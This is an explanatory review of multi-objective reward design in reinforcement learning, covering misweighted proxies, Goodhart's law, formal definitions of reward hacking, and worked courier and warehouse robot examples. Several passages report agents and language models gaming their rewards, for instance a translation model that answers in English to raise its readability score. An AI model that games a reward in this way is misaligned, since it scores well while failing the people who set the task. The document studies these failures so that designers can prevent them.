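# When Reward Weights Go Wrong: Neglected and Over-Pursued Objectives in Multi-Objective Reward Design

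## Weighted rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. In most practical tasks the designers want several things, so the reward adds up several objectives, each multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts. Misweighting means having the right objectives but the wrong relative weights. An agent trained on a misweighted reward may neglect something its designers care about, or pursue something else well past the point where it is useful, while its score keeps rising.

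### From several objectives to one number

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. The policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and is usually a neural network. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less, and J(π) is the average return of π. Training changes the policy to increase J(π). A language model fits the same scheme if we treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action.

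With K objectives r1 to rK, the weighted sum (also called linear scalarisation) is

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wK·rK

A courier robot that earns 1 for each delivery and loses 10 for each collision has the reward R = deliveries − 10 × collisions. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all the weights leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Weighted sums are appealing largely because they are convenient. Standard algorithms maximise one number, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that a weighted linear combination can always be rewritten as an ordinary problem with a single reward. Because the return is itself a sum, the return on R is the weighted sum of the returns on the separate objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) traces a more principled defence to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis",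 which holds that anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how designers usually choose reward weights, using the example of a water reservoir with a hydro-electric plant. The designer sets a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power produced in each time step, and a negative reward for each step in which irrigation falls short. The designer then trains the agent, looks at its behaviour, changes the numbers and retrains it until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues think this is a poor method. The designer tries only a few of the many possible weightings, so an acceptable result may still be far from the best one available. Doubling the reward for power does not generally double the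 power produced. The engineer who picks the numbers also ends up deciding how much flood risk a unit of electricity is worth, which should be a government's decision.

Language-model developers also use weighted sums of rewards. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes the weighted sum as a standard first step in training on several rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) cites the model Kimi k1.5, whose developers added an explicitly weighted length-based reward to the original reward.

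### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is the score that expresses what the designers want. Often nobody has written it down, so the agent trains on a proxy reward instead, and the two can diverge. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and more. Many of these are hard to measure, and the designer would also have to weigh them carefully against each other.

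Suppose the true reward for the courier robot is deliveries − 10 × collisions, but the designer, who saw hardly any collisions in early trials, sets the collision weight at 1. The proxy is then deliveries − collisions. It includes the right quantities but exceeds the true reward by 9 × collisions, so it is accurate for a robot that never hits anything and becomes less accurate as collisions increase.

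### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives two examples. School tests lose their value as a sign of ability once teachers teach to them, and when planners set a quota for nails by weight, workers made huge, useless ones.

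El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. For a weighted sum with the wrong weights, the gap can be calculated directly. In the courier example it is 9 × collisions, so the danger grows with the number of collisions a high-scoring policy can have.

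*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Its models have one metric and one goal. A weighted sum is also one metric, so we can ask which of the mechanisms a wrong weight can trigger.

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between the metric and the goal. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for high values of the metric therefore selects partly for noise, and the goal comes out lower than the metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A wrong weight causes a similar error. If the designer picks the best of a hundred courier policies by the proxy, the extra 9 × collisions has likely inflated the winner's score. This error always has the same direction, unlike random noise, so more trials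 will not average it out.

People who set reward weights have the most reason to worry about extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes the system outside the range where the relationship between metric and goal was observed. The metric may have left out terms that were too small to notice in the old range, or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge was built for and the gauge reads low. A wrong weight fits the first case well. While the robot drives slowly, collisions are near zero under every policy, so the proxy and the true reward rank the policies almost identically, and a weight of 1 looks fine however much it is tested at low speed. Training then leads the robot to drive faster because higher speed earns more proxy reward. At high speed, collisions vary a great deal between policies, and the weight begins to matter.

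Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody intervenes on the metric in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, a teacher who drills test technique raises the scores on two tests, but the scores become a weaker measure of the skills that used to connect them. A weight does not break such a link, because it does not change how collisions happen or how the robot counts them. However, a causal error can produce a wrong weight. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a reward model, a network trained to score answers, in a case where longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are both long and good. The reward model may learn to score length, and training against it then yields longer answers that are no better. In the weighted sum, this error gives length a positive weight when its true weight is zero.

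Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own aims. The standard example, which may be apocryphal, is a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, adds the example of Enron, an energy company that moved electricity prices by planning its maintenance around the market's known rules. An outsider who knows what a system undervalues can exploit the wrong weight, though the wrong weight does not create such an agent.

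*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" hardly resembles what the original law was about. Both complaints seem fair, but neither applies to the extremal variant, through which a wrong weight causes most of its harm.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a precise test. Two reward functions form a hackable pair, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′). In words, the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. Two weighted sums of the same objectives can easily be such a pair:

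| | Deliveries | Collisions | Proxy (collision weight 1) | True reward (collision weight 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Policy B | 14 | 2 | 12 | −6 |

Policy B makes four more deliveries but causes two more collisions, or two extra deliveries per extra collision. Accepting an extra collision raises the proxy reward if it brings more than one extra delivery, but raises the true reward only if it brings more than ten. Any change in behaviour that adds between one and ten deliveries per extra collision will therefore look like an improvement to a designer who looks at the proxy, but will lower the true reward.

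The size of a harmless error in the weights depends on what the agent can do. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a proxy that values each room at 1. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy never reverses a ranking, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, cleaning it alone is worth more than cleaning the other two rooms (3 against 2.5), but the proxy ranks it lower (1 against 2).

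The safe case stops being safe if the robot can clean a room with some probability, rather than always or never. A robot that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom one time in five earns 1.2 under the proxy and 1.3 in true value, while a robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 1 and 2. The first robot scores higher under the proxy but lower in true value, even with the milder true values. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Nearly any error in the ratio of two weights therefore makes the proxy hackable.

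They concede that the definition is strict, "arguably too strict", and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", since a reversed pair can exist without training ever coming near it. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a less strict standard, which starts from a base policy, an existing, ordinary way of behaving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. If the courier company already operates by policy A, switching to policy B is hacking under this definition too. If its present fleet has a true reward of −20, the switch is an improvement and therefore not hacking, even though the proxy and the true reward still rank A and B in opposite orders. The first definition is more useful for judging whether a weight could mislead, while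 the second helps judge whether training on that weight has made outcomes worse.

### Wrong weight, wrong concept, wrong scope

A proxy can go wrong for reasons unrelated to its weights. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies for simulated tasks. Their paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorts the proxies into three kinds and explains each kind with an example from road traffic.

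In misweighting, the proxy and the true reward contain the same objectives but differ in the relative importance they assign to them. For example, if the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, a designer who sets the acceleration weight too low penalises emissions too little. A wrong concept, which Pan and colleagues call "ontological" misspecification, means that the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. Congestion could mean long commutes or low average speed, and the two usually agree. But a controller can raise the average speed by stopping the few cars waiting to merge onto a highway, so the people in them never get to work. Wrong scope concerns where or when the designer measures. A city that monitors only its highways because monitoring every road is too expensive may push its congestion onto local streets.

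The categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic-control reward that ignores political cost as a case of wrong concept, but it could also be described as a weighted sum in which political cost has a weight of zero. The unmonitored local streets likewise have a weight of zero. For someone repairing a reward, the useful question is whether changing a weight would be enough or whether the designer must first find a way to measure something new.

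### Neglect, over-focus and collateral harm

Neglect occurs when the trained agent scores badly on an objective because giving it up raises the total reward. An agent that has failed to learn may also score badly, but this is not neglect, because a better policy would earn more of the proxy reward, and longer or better training may fix the problem. Under neglect, better training makes the agent give up the objective more thoroughly. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) gives a simple example, a control task with penalties for time taken and for accelerating backward or forward. In the three runs where the time penalty had a weight of zero, the agent learned to do nothing, which avoided the acceleration penalty.

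Over-focus occurs when the agent keeps increasing one objective after doing so stops serving the true reward. The courier robot that goes from ten deliveries to fourteen, and has two collisions in doing so, is over-focused on deliveries and neglects safety. Over-focus and neglect often occur together because a collision weight that is too low makes the delivery weight too high relative to it.

Wang and Huang (2026), in the preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give an economic account of both. It builds on a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. They conclude that the agent over-invests in a quality whose weight in the evaluation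 is above its true weight and under-invests in one whose weight is below it, "even though the dimension is observable". The direction of the effect is plausible, but their condition is too simple. Objectives compete for a fixed budget, so comparing one objective's weight with its true weight isn't enough to predict whether it will get too much effort or too little. If the evaluation overstates one weight by a tenth and another tenfold, the agent will shift effort from the first to the second, although both weights are too high.

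Collateral harm occurs when changing one objective's weight damages another objective whose weight stayed the same. Suppose the courier reward also has a term for parcels that arrive intact. If the designer lowers the collision weight and leaves the parcel weight alone, the robot collides more often and breaks more parcels, so the parcel score drops. Checking the parcel weight will not reveal the cause.

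The measurements can be correct in all of these cases. Policy B makes fourteen deliveries and has two collisions, and a reviewer who checks the robot's log against video will find both counts correct. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) extend Skalse and colleagues' definition to language models trained on several rewards, and stress that the failure "occurs with legitimate channels as well as flawed ones". A model rewarded for correctness and brevity may learn to give a bare wrong guess. Its scores for correctness and length are both accurate, and the fault is in how they are combined.

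An engineer cannot tell from the total reward which kind of fault is present. A sensor that misses half of all collisions, with a collision weight of 10, has the same average effect on training as a perfect sensor with a weight of 5. To distinguish the two cases, the engineer has to record each objective separately and check the count against an independent source. If the count is right but the behaviour is still unacceptable, a better sensor will not help.

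## What happens when one weight is lowered

A hypothetical warehouse robot can learn only three policies. The table lists each policy's hourly averages, with speeding measured as minutes above the warehouse's speed limit.

| Policy | Deliveries (D) | Speeding (S) | Collisions (C) | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| Medium | 14 | 4 | 0.3 | 8.5 |
| Fast | 18 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

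The reward is R = D − wS·S − wC·C, and the designers intend wS = 1 and wC = 5. With those weights, the slow policy is best and the fast policy is very poor.

Suppose someone sets the speeding weight, wS, too low and leaves the collision weight at 5. The slow policy still earns 9.5, because it never speeds. The medium policy earns 12.5 − 4wS and the fast policy 13 − 12wS. Slow and medium tie at wS = 0.75, and medium and fast tie at 0.0625, so training will produce the slow policy above 0.75, the medium policy between the two values, and the fast policy below 0.0625.

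| Speeding weight | Slow earns | Medium earns | Fast earns | Policy learned | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 1.0 | Slow | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 3.4 | Slow | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 4.6 | Medium | 0.3 |
| 0.07 | 9.5 | 12.22 | 12.16 | Medium | 0.3 |
| 0.06 | 9.5 | 12.26 | 12.28 | Fast | 1.0 |
| 0 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 | Fast | 1.0 |

### Plateaus and jumps

Lowering the speeding weight from 0.7 to 0.07 has no effect on the robot, but lowering it to 0.06 triples the speeding and more than triples the collisions. A designer who tried only weights between 0.7 and 0.07 would conclude that this weight hardly matters.

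The jump does not appear in the total reward. At the threshold of 0.0625, the medium and fast policies both earn 12.25, so the training score changes smoothly even though the intended reward drops from 8.5 to 1. Near the threshold, the two policies earn almost the same total reward, and chance differences between training runs may determine which one the robot learns.

This pattern is general. If we plot each policy's reward against one weight, we get a straight line for each policy, and the best achievable reward is the upper edge of all the lines. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes this edge as piecewise linear and convex. One policy is best along each straight piece, and the best policy changes at each corner. With many policies, the pieces can be so short that behaviour seems to change gradually.

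With trained agents, too, changing a weight can have little effect over some range. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024) describes an agent that had to keep an attacker out of a simulated network while preserving access for ordinary users. The experimenters moved weight from defence to access in steps of 0.1. Policies with an access weight between 0 and 0.2 performed similarly. Between 0.3 and 0.6, users gained a lot of access with little loss of defence. Above 0.6, the agent over-focused on access, and the attacker got much further into the network while users gained hardly anything.

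A wide plateau can also help designers, because they can stop fine-tuning the weight once they reach it. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) describes a task in which an agent controlling a simulated arm had to react to a signal. Without a penalty for effort, any completion bonus between 0.5 and 100 led to 100% accuracy. But when an effort penalty was added with too large a weight, the agent failed the task. Designers on a plateau still don't know how far they can change a weight before performance drops. They could instead set a limit on speeding and let the training procedure find the weight that enforces it.

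Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a case in which optimizing a slightly wrong reward produces the worst possible policy. Their agent spends most of its time in a common state that takes long to leave. It then passes through an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 per step, to a goal worth a large amount M, and returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep repeating this cycle. Suppose the proxy reward gives M/20 for each step in the intermediate state, because being there looks like progress. If a full cycle takes 100 steps, repeating it earns roughly M/100 per step under the proxy, while staying in the intermediate state earns M/20. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

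This is the same kind of threshold as the robot's. The average reward is the sum of the shares of time the agent spends in each state, weighted by the states' rewards. Marklund and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to two features of the environment: the agent can't visit the valuable state often, and it can stay as long as it likes in a poor state that leads there. They prove the result only for this small example, although they expect the problem in more complex environments too.

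### Why collisions rise when their weight has not changed

Collisions rise from 0.1 an hour under the slow policy to 1.0 under the fast one, although the penalty for each collision is unchanged. This is collateral harm: driving fast causes collisions, so the penalty on speeding had also been preventing them.

Moving from the medium to the fast policy adds four deliveries and 0.7 collisions. At a collision weight of 5, the extra collisions subtract 3.5 points, so the fast policy scores half a point higher before speeding is counted. The medium policy scores higher overall only because the fast policy is penalized for eight more minutes of speeding. If the speeding weight were zero, the robot would learn the fast policy at a collision weight of 5, the medium policy at a weight between about 5.7 and 20, and the slow policy only at a weight above 20.

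Someone who lowers a weight can predict the direction of one effect. If training finds the best policy each time, lowering the weight on speeding can never reduce speeding. To see why, write Q for the rest of the reward. Let policy x be best at weight w, and let x′ be best at a lower weight w′. Then

Q(x) − w·S(x) ≥ Q(x′) − w·S(x′)

Q(x′) − w′·S(x′) ≥ Q(x) − w′·S(x)

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives (w − w′)·(S(x′) − S(x)) ≥ 0, so x′ speeds at least as much as x. Collisions and the other individual objectives inside Q can each rise or fall, depending on how the environment connects them with speeding.

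*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) shows both effects in a robot that explores houses. As the experimenters raised the weight on safety from 0.2 to 0.9, the safety reward increased and the exploration reward decreased. Exploring conflicts with staying away from walls and narrow places, so this tradeoff was easy to foresee. The warehouse robot's designers could also have foreseen theirs, but only by asking what speeding causes as well as how much they dislike it.

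### How a new term dilutes the old ones

A designer can weaken a weight's influence without changing its value by adding another term to the reward. Suppose the warehouse keeps all the original weights at their intended values but adds a punctuality bonus, which gives the slow policy 0 points an hour, the medium policy 3 and the fast policy 8. The slow policy still earns 9.5 points an hour, but the medium policy now earns 11.5 and the fast policy 9. The robot switches from the slow policy to the medium one, and its collisions triple.

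Adding the bonus raised both thresholds. The robot now needs a speeding weight above 1.5 to stay slow, up from 0.75, and it turns fast below 0.69, up from 0.0625. The intended weight of 1 was above the old threshold for staying slow but is below the new one. A designer who had tested the speeding weight before adding the bonus would have to test it again.

The punctuality bonus is also very similar to the existing delivery reward. Compared with the slow policy, the medium and fast policies make 4 and 8 more deliveries and earn 3 and 8 more points for punctuality. Adding the bonus is therefore almost the same as doubling the delivery reward, which is the same as halving both penalties because only the ratios between weights matter. When several reward terms all increase with speed, they count speed several times.

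Dilution is a mistake if the designers meant the bonus as a minor extra, or added it only to help the robot learn, and still think the slow policy is best. In that case, they can keep the robot slow by giving the bonus a weight below one third. But if the warehouse really values punctuality at this rate, the medium policy is better and the old reward was incomplete.

### Effective weight

The collision term influences the robot's choice of speed less than the speeding term does, even though the intended weights are 5 for collisions and 1 for speeding. Between the slow and the fast policy, the collision term changes by 4.5 points (5 × 0.9), the delivery term by 8, and the speeding term by 12. An objective's effective weight, which is its influence in training, depends on its assigned weight, its units, and how much the agent's behaviour can change the quantity. If all three policies had 0.1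 collisions an hour, even a collision weight of a million would not affect the robot's choice of speed.

A change of units alone can change which policy the robot learns. If the robot's log records speeding in hours instead of minutes, the fast policy's 12 minutes become 0.2 hours, and a weight of 1 subtracts 0.2 points from the reward instead of 12. This is equivalent to a weight of about 0.017 per minute, well below the threshold of 0.0625, so the robot learns the fast policy.

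The same problem is less visible in rewards for language models. Developers often have a second model, the judge, score answers on a list of criteria called a rubric, then add up the scores with equal weights. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that satisfy the criterion minus its average score for answers that do not. The criterion's real coefficient in the reward is its weight multiplied by its gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged about 22 points with a standard deviation of about 9. At equal weights, a criterion with a gain of 30 counts three times as much as one with a gain of 10.

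Rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain made the rewards worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, even though they used the correct labels. The judge's raw scores ranked 75.3% of answer groups entirely correctly on one dataset and 14.9% on another. After rescaling, those shares fell to 70.3% and 12.4%. One reason is that dividing a score by a small gain also magnifies its random errors. The imbalance in the original scores still did harm. They ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when it favoured the better answer, but only 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Unequal influence is therefore a fault when it is accidental, but giving a criterion less influence may be right if the judge can barely assess it.

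The training algorithm can also change the effective weights. GRPO, a training method for language models, scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) examine the effect of adding up several rewards and then standardising the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the training signal is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the second reward almost entirely determines the training signal.

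Ichihara and colleagues also trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with equally weighted rewards for accuracy and readability. With a Llama model of three billion parameters, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. A separate judge model rated the trained model's translations above the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers standardised each reward before adding them, this figure rose to 68.8%.

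Random noise can give a reward a high standard deviation, whatever the agent does. In a simpler test by the same group, an agent chose among 50 options under three rewards, and most of the variance in the highest-variance reward came from random noise. Ordinary GRPO learned the other two rewards slowly or not at all.

*Two is better than one* (2026) measures how a reward's scale affects the gradient, which determines how training changes the network. One reward was a voting score between 0 and 1, and the other measured the model's certainty in its own answer, on a scale that depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. Without separate normalisation, the certainty reward dominated the gradient by about a factor of ten.

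The right weight can depend on settings unrelated to the objectives. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) steered a robot's existing policy towards a requested route and varied the size of each steering step. A weight of 1 was best at a step size of 8, but its result dropped to 55.6% at a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 still worked at the largest step size but performed worse at the smallest. A weight from another project is therefore hard to interpret without that project's units, range of behaviour and training settings.

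### Policies that no weights can select

So far, every policy has been best for some speeding weight, but some policies are not best for any positive weights. Suppose we want two objectives to be high, and three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on them. The third policy is on the Pareto front, which means that no other available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other, and many people would choose it. With positive weights a and b, it earns 4(a + b). The better of the other two earns 10 times the larger weight, which is at least 5(a + b), so no positive weights select the balanced policy.

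We can see why by plotting the three policies as points, with one objective on each axis. For given weights, all points with the same reward lie on a straight line, and changing the ratio of the weights tilts the line. The best policy is the last point the line touches as we slide it outward. The point (4, 4) lies between the origin and the segment that joins (10, 0) and (0, 10), so however we tilt the line, it reaches one of those two points last. A balanced policy at (6, 6) would lie beyond the segment, and it would have the highest reward whenever the ratio of the weights was between 2/3 and 3/2.

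The warehouse robot is close to this situation. If the medium policy made 12 deliveries instead of 14, the robot would not choose it at any speeding weight while the collision weight stayed at 5. It would switch directly from the slow policy to the fast one when the speeding weight fell to about 0.29.

The problem is familiar in engineering design. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, already called weighted sums with varying weights a standard technique for generating the Pareto front. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested the technique on learning agents in small simulated worlds. Eleven weight settings failed to recover the whole front, and the weighted sum had difficulty finding policies that lie in a dent like the one at (4, 4). The agents also lost some good policies they had found earlier in training, so the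 shape of the front was not the only cause. Other rules for combining objectives, such as scoring each policy by its worst objective, can select the balanced policy.

A good objection is that there is no reason to want (4, 4). An agent that tosses a coin before each run and follows the first policy on heads and the second on tails scores (5, 5) on average, which is better on both objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) confirms the general result that weighted sums can find every policy on the Pareto front if policies may act at random, and may miss some only if policies must be deterministic. On this view, the balanced policy is inferior and the weighted sum should pass over it.

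The objection is sound when the results add up for the same person. A mine that digs up one mineral on Mondays and another on Tuesdays has both by the end of the week. The objection fails when each run affects a different person. In the survey's example, if a system that recommends drugs gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither, the averages look excellent, but each patient has reason to complain.

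The two situations differ in whether we judge outcomes before or after averaging them. Suppose a treatment's value is the product of its two scores, so that complete failure on either makes it worthless. If we average over patients first, the coin toss gives (5, 5) and a value of 25, compared with 16 for the balanced treatment. If we calculate each patient's value first and then average, the coin toss is worth 0, because every patient gets either (10, 0) or (0, 10), while the balanced treatment is still worth 16. Hayes and colleagues point out that with a weighted sum, both orders lead to the same policies. A weighted sum therefore can't express a preference for every run to turn out acceptably.

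*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds that we can judge each moment separately, which suits cases where a particular combination is dangerous. A warehouse might tolerate some speeding and some time near people, but not both at once. We couldn't tell from hourly totals whether the two happened together.

Even where mixing is acceptable, choosing weights won't produce it. With a = b = 1, the policies (10, 0) and (0, 10) and every mixture of them earn 10, so the reward doesn't favour an even split. If a and b differ, one of the pure policies earns more than any mixture. A designer who wants (5, 5) has to train both policies and set up the alternation separately.

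### When the weight is zero

Giving an objective a weight of zero is the same as leaving it out of the reward. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports on an agent that controlled its acceleration along two axes, with separate rewards for saving time and fuel on each. When all the weight was on the first axis, the agent made no attempt to save time or fuel on the second. For the warehouse robot, a speeding weight of zero is no worse than 0.06, because the robot has no policy faster than the fast one, but an agent with faster policies available could speed much more.

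Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse such an agent mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes, and a human's utility U rises with each of them. A state s is possible only if it satisfies the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so all of them draw on limited resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives the robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes and rises with each one it covers. The robot then increases the proxy step by step, moving only through possible states, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

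Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final. The robot lowers the omitted attribute only because the resources it needs can be used for something else.

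The minimum might be tolerable, so this alone does not prove any harm. The main theorem gives a condition under which harm is certain. If the set of possible states with utility at least u is closed and bounded for every u, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level or below, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, so does the guarantee, because some proxy and some path keep returning to acceptable states. Roughly, the condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. One way to satisfy it, under some technical assumptions, is for the benefit each attribute yields per unit of resource to keep shrinking, eventually to nothing.

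Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path, with an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for every attribute.

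| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and utility rise together, because revenue and engagement start low and are easy to improve. After the midpoint, each further gain in revenue or engagement reduces diversity and well-being by more than the gain is worth. If the designers evaluated the system at the midpoint, they would see only improvement.

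The theorems apply only to objectives the proxy leaves out entirely, but the same example shows the effect of a small weight. If diversity and well-being have a weight of 0.1 and the other two objectives a weight of 1, the state that maximizes the proxy has about 0.7 each of diversity and well-being, and utility is 15.5. With a weight of 0.5, each is 3.2 and utility is 19. A very low weight is only slightly better than none. The outcome changes gradually with the weight because the possible states form a smooth curve, whereas the warehouse robot had only three policies to choose from.

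The most important assumption is that all the attributes compete for resources. In many real tasks, some of them support each other. For example, a warehouse robot that crashes also loses time, so rewarding deliveries alone gives it some reason to drive carefully. The theorems also assume that the robot keeps optimising to the limit, but real training stops earlier, sometimes while utility is still rising. The model shows that optimisation can drive an omitted objective down without limit under plausible conditions, but not that this will happen in a given system.

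Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing any omitted attribute. Every gain in a suitably defined proxy is then also a gain in utility. They acknowledge that this is difficult when there are many omitted attributes and some are unknown.

The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. The human should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource spent on the attribute. At the start of the recommender example, revenue and engagement have seven times the sensitivity of the other two attributes, so the designers chose the right proxy. At the midpoint all four sensitivities are equal, and from then on the same proxy does harm. Revising it in time guarantees improvement only if the robot lowers omitted attributes no further than its gains on the proxy require. Without that assumption, a robot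 could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

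## Choosing the terms and setting their first weights

A designer can settle the first weights on paper, before training anything, in six steps:

1. List the outcomes that matter in themselves.
2. List the quantities that matter only because they affect those outcomes.
3. Draw the causal links between the two lists.
4. Put the outcomes in comparable units.
5. State the exchange rates in words, such as how many deliveries one collision is worth.
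6. Check the weights against pairs of whole episodes that people can rank. (An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.)

### Outcomes, means and the links between them

For the warehouse robot, deliveries and collisions belong on the first list. Speeding probably belongs on the second, because the main reason to limit speed is to prevent collisions. If the designers had drawn an arrow from speeding to collisions, they would have seen that a lower speeding weight could mean more collisions.

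The lists also show a gap in the original weights. A penalty of 5 deliveries per collision is well below the 20 needed to keep the robot slow without a speeding term. Designers who still want slow driving must therefore have another reason to dislike speeding, perhaps that it frightens the staff. In that case, speeding also belongs on the first list.

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) condenses the advice of two standard textbooks into a rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Adding rewards for how to achieve an outcome is called reward shaping. In this section, helper terms are the rewards added this way.

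The Hungry-Thirsty task shows how much can depend on a helper term. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) placed an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scores one point for each time step in which it is not hungry, and a meal prevents hunger for only one step. Thirst does not directly affect the score, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so the agent has to keep walking between the two corners.

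Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and counted how often the agent ate in 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best reward that ignored thirst gave a hungry agent less when it was thirsty than when it was not. The best difference was only 0.04, in a reward that gave between 0.5 and 1 for having just eaten, and performance was good only in a narrow range around that value. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it ate less.

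### How experts set the numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave a version of this task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. They knew that only steps without hunger counted. The researchers computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it made the agent eat as often as the best policy under a reward for eating alone. With food and water close together, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% passed in every layout.

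The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation is and use the ratings as rewards. One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best, followed by being only hungry, being only thirsty, and being both, and gave these states rewards of 1.0, 0.3, −0.35 and −1.0. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

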